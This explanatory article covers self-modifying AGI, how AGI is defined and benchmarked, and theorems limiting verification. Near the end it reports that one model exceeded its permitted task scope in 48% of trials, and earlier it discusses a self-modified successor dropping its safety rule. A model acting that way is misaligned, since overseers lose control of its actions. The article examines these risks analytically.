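# Artificial general intelligence that can modify itself, and how its trustworthiness could be assured

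## What general ability, self-modification and justified trust mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can do, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Some AI systems can change themselves by rewriting the instructions, program code or numerical parameters that produce their behaviour. A system with both abilities poses a problem for anyone who wants to depend on it, because people gather evidence about a system by examining its current version, and after a change they may be depending on something they never examined.

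Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 that a machine able to alter its own instructions would have a mechanism for learning from experience. He added that this "does not get us very far", as The Rio Times reported in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system does one kind of task, such as playing chess or estimating whether a loan applicant will repay. A general system handles many kinds of task, including kinds its builders never listed. Much of that breadth depends on transfer, which means using what one has learned in one domain to do better in another. For example, a student who learns algebra may then find physics problems easier without extra physics lessons. An AI system would also show transfer if practice at programming made it better at planning a laboratory experiment.

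General ability makes a system harder to vouch for. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that classifies medical samples. The model may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with rarer features, even though the task looks the same. Users of a general system will constantly give it unfamiliar cases, and nobody can list them all in advance.

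### What a system can change about itself

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce language. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and these ordinarily stay the same while people use the model. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls such models "fundamentally static" and contrasts them with self-evolving agents. An agent is a model running inside a program that lets it act, for example by searching files or executing code. Under the survey's definition, an agent is self-evolving only if it changes in response to its own experience, the change is meant to improve its later performance, and the change lasts, so following a user's one-off instruction does not qualify.

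A self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own code, parameters, memory or method of improvement. The system's successor is either the modified system or a new system that the original built.

The lightest changes are to prompts and memory, the text a model reads before it acts. Agents already store notes on what worked and consult them next time. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists this practice among the four main directions of research on self-evolving agents. The weights stay the same, so deleting the notes restores the earlier system.

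An agent can also rewrite the code around the model: its tools, its sequence of steps, and the program that controls when the model runs. Research systems do this too. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 as producing successive coding agents around a model whose weights never change.

Changing the weights is a deeper form of self-modification, and until recently such changes always went through a training algorithm. Zhang and Li give the example of SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training data and settings, and a standard fine-tuning step then computes the new weights. Google Research published a related method in October 2026, which Search Engine Journal discussed in *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. A model using this method has scheduled "sleep" phases in which it moves what it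 learned during use into its long-term weights. People set the training rules, and the method is research rather than a product feature.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model that edited its own weights without a training algorithm. The model, which had 27 billion weights, was given access to them, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a Python workspace that blocked every training tool. It could run itself 20 times per session to test an edit. Its best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had never seen. In five of eight sessions it withdrew its edit and kept its original weights. Smaller models of the same family did much worse. One with 9 billion weights submitted an edit even though its own tests counted against it, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

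Each of those sessions started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. In Zhang and Li's experiment, the model wrote an edit to itself, and the edited model then wrote the next one. This continued for five generations, with each edit accepted only if it raised the score on 500 hidden problems. Four generations produced an accepted edit. Accuracy on a separate set of problems, which were not used to choose the edits, rose modestly from 76.30% to 77.75%.

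In a better-known result from the same month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed another model's weights, not its own. It edited a model thousands of times smaller than itself and raised that model's score on a mathematics test about sixfold, as Hindustan Times reported in *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*.

The deepest change a system can make is to its own improvement procedure, which determines how it finds candidate changes and which ones it keeps. Today's systems change this procedure only in part. In Zhang and Li's loop, the model is its own editor, so the editor changes from one generation to the next, but people chose the editing tools, the limits on the size of an edit and the rule for accepting one. Gao and colleagues describe fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration rather than the norm.

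### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that one party takes towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* makes this distinction, and Jacovi and colleagues apply it to AI. An AI system is trustworthy if it does what people rely on it to do. Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy "to some contract", meaning that it is capable of keeping a stated commitment. Whether an AI system is trustworthy therefore depends on the commitment in question, since a model might keep the commitment "diagnose accurately" but break the commitment "treat patients of all races equally".

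Since the attitude and the property can vary separately, there are four combinations.

| | People trust it | People do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| **It does what people rely on it to do** | An accurate diagnostic program that doctors use | An equally accurate program that every doctor ignores |
| **It does not** | An error-prone program with a polished screen that every doctor follows | A program whose errors doctors have noticed, and which they leave switched off |

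Outside computing, too, people commonly trust what is untrustworthy and distrust what is trustworthy. Onora O'Neill's examples in *What makes a Good Auditor?* are the investors who gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and the parents who refused the MMR vaccine and so exposed children to measles. Jacovi and colleagues note that too much trust in machines leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse.

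It is easy to measure how much people trust a group. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, and measuring trust does not measure it. O'Neill argues that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can be wrong, despite an advertiser's claim that they cannot. Likewise, the number of people who use an AI system does not show that it is trustworthy. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill rejects more trust as a goal and proposes trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused".

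### When trust is justified

Philosophers disagree about what trust involves beyond reliance. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), describes it as accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular walks to set their clocks, but if he had slept in, they would have been disappointed rather than betrayed. On this view trust requires good will from the trusted party, and it is unclear whether a machine has any. O'Neill and some other philosophers deny that good will is necessary, since people seem to trust strangers without presuming it. Assessing whether an AI system is dependable does not require settling that dispute, because Baier and O'Neill both hold that sensible trust needs grounds. For O'Neill, the grounds are evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand.

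On Baier's account, to trust someone is to leave something in their care, usually with some discretion, and they can fail by taking on too much. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. A general AI system can do enough different things to fail in this way, and a high score on its assigned task would not rule that out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who really is trustworthy. A careful buyer can have excellent evidence for a machine that then fails, while a careless buyer can choose a reliable one by luck. Jacovi and colleagues add that trust is warranted only if the model's actual trustworthiness causes it. If a user trusts a model because its interface looks professional, that trust would not change if the predictions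 got worse behind the same interface. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the original model happens to be good. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, altering the model's real ability, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

That test does not specify how much evidence is enough, which depends on what happens if the system fails. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small piece of AI-written code that repairs a fault. A developer who reads the code before accepting it will probably catch a mistake, but if the AI agent installs it without review, a subtle mistake may go unnoticed until the software fails in use. The same code therefore calls for stronger evidence when no one reviews it. Justified trust here means relying on a system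 because the evidence is good enough for the stakes.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

To gather such evidence, people need to say what they are relying on the system to do. A specification is a precise statement of the requirements an answer or a system must meet. Verification establishes that the answer or system meets them, by proof or another stated check.

A test runs the system on chosen cases and looks at the results. According to Jacovi and colleagues, drawing a conclusion about other cases requires assuming that the test cases represent future ones, that conditions will not shift much, and that the score measures the commitment one cares about. A proof derives the conclusion for every case the specification covers, including cases nobody has tried. It also relies on assumptions, such as that the computer executes the program as written, and it is only as useful as the specification,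 which may state the wrong requirement.

A check is sound if it never accepts anything bad and complete if it never rejects anything good. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) states both properties for an approval gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. Let *J* be the true quality of a system, *p* the current system and *q* the proposed successor. The gate is sound if it approves *q* only when *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), and complete if it approves *q* whenever *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). Either property is trivial to get alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

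Gates in practice usually fall short of both, because they measure a score instead of *J*. Zhang and Li's gate accepted one edit for a gain of 0.10 percentage points, which is two more correct answers out of 2,000 (four answers to each of 500 problems). A gain that small could easily be due to chance, and an equally small loss due to chance would have led the gate to reject a real improvement.

### One program that sorts lists

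For example, the specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers has two parts. Each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it, and the output must contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it appeared there. Without the second part, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification.

Checking a single answer from a sorting program is easy. If the input is 3, 1, 2, 1 and the output is 1, 1, 2, 3, the checker compares neighbouring numbers to confirm that they are in order, then confirms that each number appears as often in the output as in the input. The output 1, 2, 3 fails because a 1 is missing. This check is sound and complete, and the person running it doesn't need to form an opinion of the program.

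Showing that the program always sorts is harder. Twenty different numbers can be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion orders, so a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 77 years to check lists of twenty alone. A proof avoids this testing by using the program's structure. Suppose the program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place among those already in order. A single number is in order. If the first *k* numbers are in order, inserting the next leaves all *k* + 1 in order, with none lost. The program therefore sorts a list of any length.

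If the program rewrites itself to run faster, someone has to prove the new version correct as well, because the original proof was about inserting numbers one at a time and the successor may work quite differently. One remedy is a rule that the program may install a successor only with a proof that the successor sorts correctly. But a second version could sort correctly and drop the rule, which would let later versions install anything. The guarantee therefore has to cover both the sorting and the rule, for every later version. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, argue that, for this reason, a highly capable AI system needs a good starting design and must also have no motive to remove its safeguards. They add that a realistic account has to allow for an earlier version that cannot predict what a later one will do, and so must judge it by its general properties.

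The sorting program raises three questions that apply to any AI system: whether anyone can check a given answer, whether people can rely on the system when nobody checks, and whether that reliability survives the system's next change to itself. A yes to one does not settle the others. A bad sorting program is safe to use if a separate checker that it cannot alter tests every list and discards the wrong ones. But a program that has been proved correct loses that assurance when it rewrites itself. For a general system, even the first question is harder, because nobody has a specification as exact as the one for a sorted list for much of what people would ask of it, such as medical advice or a research plan.

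## How general intelligence is defined and tested

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, for systems that rival the human brain and can do almost any job that would otherwise need a human mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Neither proposed a test. Later definitions differ mainly in the evidence they require, which may be reward earned in simulated worlds, speed of learning, scores on tests designed for people, or success at paid work. A system can do very well by one of these measures and badly by another.

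### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They consider an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well it is doing. Whatever supplies the observations and rewards is the environment, such as a chess game or a simulated factory. One number summarises how well the agent does across all environments:

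Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in *E*

Here π is the agent, or more exactly the rule it uses to choose each action based on everything that has happened so far. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, and μ is one of them. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits. The weighted sum over all environments, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

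Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can work out *K* for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Joel Veness estimated Υ in 2011 by testing agents on a random sample of programs. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the ranking of agents depends entirely on the choice of language.

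The definition makes no comparison with people. It ranks agents, but it sets no level at which an agent becomes an AGI.

### Speed of learning

François Chollet objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can make a system skilled at any task with enough training data. Suppose one person needs 20 games to reach a certain standard at chess and another needs 20,000. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more from each game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains at unfamiliar tasks relative to the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. His formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so in practice a series of puzzle tests, ARC-AGI, stands in for it.

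The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of coloured grid puzzles. A few examples show a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, and learn it just as efficiently.

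ARC-AGI-3's scoring follows from that definition. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level's score is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the AI needed, with the result squared. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and an AI that used fewer actions earned no bonus.

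Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and the models covered in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* were still below 1% in May. Scores then rose quickly, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* in July and in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, which covers the results the foundation released on December 4.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, provider's own setup |
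|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (by July 2026) | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (by December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (by December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (by December 2026) | 81.2% | |

AI systems can now solve most of the older grid puzzles too. The winner of the foundation's 2026 competition solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the winner a year earlier. The foundation is preparing a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

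The two columns in the table differ only in the harness, the software around the model. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's version also preserves the model's internal reasoning state between moves and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's version with its reasoning effort set to "none". That was 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

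Researchers disagree about which column measures the system's intelligence. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass in the standard harness. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use, though they concede that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. The choice matters more for a system that can modify itself, because if it can rewrite its own harness, it may be able to shift its score by tens of points without changing its weights.

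A rising score can also mean that developers have learned to prepare models for the test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, and found a much smaller gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. According to The Decoder, that pattern fits training on similar puzzles, although nobody outside Anthropic knows what data the company used. In an earlier experiment with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game using a harness hand-built for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same harness.

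GPT-6 Astra did beat people on the narrower measure of efficiency. In its provider's harness, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median player who finished the level. ARC Prize says it had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. It also says that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and that it does not regard Astra as an AGI.

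### Levels of performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, classifies AI systems on a grid instead of drawing a single line between AGI and everything else. One axis is performance compared with people, and the other is generality. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

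| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | | Calculator software | Online crowd work by people |
| 1, emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3, expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
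| 4, virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5, superhuman | Better than everyone | The protein-structure program AlphaFold | None |

A system can be superhuman on the grid and still not be general. Morris and colleagues did not settle which tasks a general system should face, so two evaluators could place the same model on different rows.

Burnell and colleagues addressed that gap in March 2026 with a list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

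Their procedure has three stages. Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, preferably hidden ones that it can neither see in advance nor change. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten figures with no overall score. In their view, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness.

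The paper reports no results from the procedure, and its profiles describe imaginary systems. One reason is a shortage of tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties where the shortage is worst. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for designing tests of these faculties.

### Ten domains and one total

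*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a total score. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests come from psychometrics, the measurement of human mental abilities, and its framework follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Researchers developed that theory over a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together.

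Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding other people's mental states, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player must work out the sorting rule while being told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 reasoning points, losing 2 on induction and 1 on adaptation. The domain scores add up to a total out of 100, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

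| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

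These totals are out of date, but no official ones have replaced them. In August 2026 the framework's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The ARC-AGI results can't provide a new total, because puzzles of that kind fall under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was only 3 points short of full marks. A model with full marks in that category and GPT-5's scores in the others would total only 60.

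Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage because neither could retain anything new in tasks such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation or applying a formatting rule that the user had explained days before. It is unclear how much credit an agent should get for the notes it keeps in files. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long inputs and outside databases as "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to ignore how a system's memory works and measure only how well it keeps track of information. An agent with a good notes file might therefore do well on Burnell and colleagues' assessment of memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues would still say it lacks a real memory.

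### What a total can hide

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the equal weights let quick reactions make up for an inability to remember anything. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still earns 9 points for its speed. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this, writing that a system could score 90 overall with nothing for memory storage and still have a disabling amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

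Combining the ten scores with a geometric mean would expose such a gap. This method multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, so a zero in any domain makes the total zero. A system that scored 100% in nine domains and 10% in the other would get 91 on the ordinary average but about 79 on the geometric mean.

That remedy can be too harsh, however. A profoundly deaf adult would score almost zero on auditory processing, but no sensible measure of general intelligence should conclude that this person has none. Memory is a harder case. Henry Molaison, an American patient who lost the ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still did well on intelligence tests but needed care for the rest of his life. Whether a gap is disabling depends on what the system is for. A research assistant needs memory from one day to the next, while a translation program can manage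 without it, so no single set of weights is right for both.

### Whether human tests fit machines

A more basic objection is that a test score may not indicate the same ability in a machine as in a person. A person who can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head probably has an excellent working memory, but nobody would conclude that about a pocket calculator. Inferring an underlying ability from a score depends on facts about people, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll groupings describe how people differ from one another.

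Language models show a superficially similar pattern. Ilić and Gignac found in 2024, across 591 models and 12 tests, that models good at one test tended to be good at the others. But *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the pattern is stable. On four benchmarks, a single underlying dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models in 2023 and 2024. After the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, that share fell to 64%, and a second dimension became more than half as important as the first.

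The same paper describes a study in which researchers ranked language models by their scores on human psychometric tests and then by their behaviour on matching tasks. The rankings did not agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Sexism and racism are attitudes rather than cognitive abilities, so the result is only indirect evidence against a battery of reasoning and memory tests. It does show that a test that works on people can mislead researchers when they apply it to machines.

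Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human yardstick on the grounds that people are the only example of general intelligence anyone has. Using a list that psychologists drew up long before the current models also makes it harder to change the criteria after the fact. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the battery with preventing anyone from passing by choosing a favourable subset of domains, but notes that breadth here means covering ten domains, not coping with new conditions inside them. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some parts of human cognition are irrelevant to machines, and that machines have abilities that the list omits. On this evidence, the batteries are useful for finding weaknesses, but a full score would be weak grounds for expecting humanlike competence on tasks outside them.

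### Lasting learning and self-modification

None of these definitions requires a system to rewrite its own code. Legg and Hutter's formula depends only on the actions an agent takes and the rewards it receives, so an agent that rewrites itself and one that never changes get the same Υ if they act alike. Chollet's definition centers on learning, but an ARC-AGI-3 player only has to learn within one game, which a model with fixed weights can do by keeping notes. Theorists proving things about AGI sometimes use a formal condition instead, such as human-level reasoning or Turing-completeness (the ability to run any program, given enough time and memory), and neither condition involves change over time.

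Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to requiring self-modification. A system cannot score 100 under their definition without storing new information long-term, and they suggest that a module that continually adjusts the model's weights could do this. A system that meets their definition would therefore almost certainly modify itself. Burnell and colleagues are less strict. They say in a footnote that a truly adaptable system should learn and retain new skills over time, but accept that many current systems learn only in training or within a single conversation.

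Hendrycks and colleagues treat the ability to improve one's own method of improvement as separate from AGI. They call a system "Recursive AI" if it can carry out the entire process of AI research and build markedly better successors without human help. They expect that such a system could arrive before or after AGI. A narrow system good only at AI research might qualify, while an AGI with the talents of an ordinary educated adult might not. The definitions also don't require transfer, though researchers have measured it in agents that rewrite their own code.

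### Whether AGI already exists

Some prominent people think AGI is already here. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the physicist who invented the term and Nvidia's chief executive had recently said so. On September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". When asked about it, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* relays these remarks from Axios.

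OpenAI's 2018 charter has a more demanding definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The launch materials for Astra did not show that it meets this definition. Tech Trenches found no result in them for GDPval, a related OpenAI test that covers tasks from 44 occupations. The omission doesn't prove that Astra would have done badly, and a good result would not have settled whether it meets the definition, because GDPval tests single tasks, not whole jobs that last for months.

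Hendrycks and colleagues reject all economic definitions because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. No published total has reached 100, but this is weak support for their prediction because no totals have been published for later models.

Part of the disagreement is over how AGI is defined. On the grid of Morris and colleagues, ChatGPT was already an "emerging AGI" in 2023, so in the weakest sense AGI has existed for years. Stronger definitions require a system to learn every skill a person can, or to match educated adults in all ten domains, and no published results show that any system does either. GPT-6 Astra did learn a certain kind of game more efficiently than most people who tried it, which is remarkable by the standards of early 2026.

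### The expert panel

A large commercial contract once depended on how AGI was defined. Under an earlier agreement, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, could have lost access to OpenAI's technology as soon as OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. Press reports said that a 2023 contract defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, which measures commercial success more than intelligence.

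Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement with OpenAI on October 28, 2025. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, the agreement moved the decision on whether AGI had been reached from OpenAI's board to an independent panel of experts, who would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft also secured its rights until 2032, including rights to models made after AGI. The panel would have given outsiders a formal role in checking a claim from a company with a financial stake in the result.

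The arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, the companies dropped the AGI clause from their agreement, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), the panel no longer exists and OpenAI has no duty to announce that it has reached AGI. Brockman welcomed the AGI era four months after the change, without a panel having to verify that AGI had been reached. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a fixed maximum, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

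### High scores and trustworthiness

If the panel had confirmed a declaration, it would have confirmed an ability. Ability is part of trustworthiness, so a low score can be a good reason not to rely on a system. But a high score doesn't show how the system will use its ability. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, which are what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks and how far it acts on human values. They leave propensities out of their ten faculties but say that propensities will strongly affect whether a system is safe and reliable.

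Evaluators have to test a model's propensities separately from its abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models faced a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra also does much better on ARC-AGI-3, so the more able model behaved better here. But two models are too few to establish a rule, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores alone would not have revealed how often Sol overstepped. Even if a model never oversteps in 300 independent trials, its true rate could be as high as 1%, which would be serious for a system that acts thousands of times a day.

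Even for ability, an average score over many tasks does not show whether a user should accept the next answer. Burnell and colleagues warn that a model can give very different results when it repeats the same complex task, and that general tests cannot replace trying a system on the work it will do. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, using a score to predict performance elsewhere requires separate evidence from new cases that match the intended use.

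GPT-6 Astra's best results in its two harnesses differed by 37 points, entirely because of software outside the weights. Even if an agent rewrote only that software, evaluators would have to measure the modified agent's ability again and test its conduct separately.

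## Theorems on checking a fixed general system

A test covers only the cases that someone tries. A program that analyzed a system's code could in principle cover every case, but mathematicians proved long before today's AI that no program can determine, for every AI system, whether it will ever misbehave. Several recent papers apply those proofs to AGI, and some conclude that nobody can verify a general system. The difficulty arises even for a system that stays the same while people check it, so self-modification does not cause it.

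### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Running a program shows which kind it is only if it finishes, because someone who has waited a year can't tell whether it would have finished the next day. For example, a program could search for positive whole numbers with *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ, where *n* is greater than 2, and stop when it finds some. Nobody knew whether this program would ever stop until 1994, when Andrew Wiles showed that it never would by proving Fermat's last theorem, some 350 years after Fermat stated it.

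Solving the halting problem would require a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program will finish. Turing's proof that no such procedure exists starts by supposing that someone has written one, called *H*. A programmer could then write another program, *D*, which reads the text of a program and uses *H* to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. *D* then loops forever if *H* answers yes and stops at once if *H* answers no.

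When *D* runs on its own text, it loops forever if *H* answers that it will finish, and stops if *H* answers that it will run forever. *H* is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Compilers, the programs that translate code for a computer to run, also routinely run on their own text.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares *H* to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. An author who looks up the entry and does the opposite will always make the catalogue wrong.

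### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem concerns behavioural properties, which depend only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs. Never deleting the user's files is a behavioural property, while having fewer than 1,000 lines is a property of the program's text. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

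The proof uses a safety checker to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete the user's files. To find out whether some program *M* halts, we can write a wrapper that runs *M* without access to any files and then deletes the user's files. The wrapper deletes them if and only if *M* halts. Running the checker on the wrapper would therefore determine whether *M* halts, which no program can do for every *M*. The same argument works for recommending a fatal dose or any other behaviour.

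The theorem excludes only a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. Checkers that give up one of these properties are common. If a programming language has a single instruction for deleting files, a checker can approve exactly the programs that lack it. This check is sound, but it is incomplete because it rejects harmless programs that contain the instruction but never reach it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which applies Rice's theorem to "intelligent moral machines", warns that the theorem does not rule out settling the question for a particular case.

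### A question a trusted system cannot answer

Rice's theorem does not identify a program on which a given checker fails. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, construct one for any AI system, and show that a person can solve it. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
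- A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. Their grounds can be a proof, a record of tests or nothing at all.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three. In the main example, the system's task is to judge whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they finish on every input. Let *A* be an AI system that always gives an answer eventually. The troublesome program has three steps:

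1. Run *A* on this program's own code.
2. If *A* answers "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, return 0 and stop.

| *A*'s answer | What the program does | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "Well-behaved" | Loops forever | No |
| "Not well-behaved" | Stops | No |
| "Don't know" | Stops | It makes no claim |

An accurate system therefore has to abstain. Someone who trusts *A* to be accurate can still work out that the program is well-behaved, because *A* will not answer "well-behaved", so the program will reach step 3 and stop. *A* may be able to reason the same way internally, but it cannot output the conclusion, because doing so would make the conclusion false.

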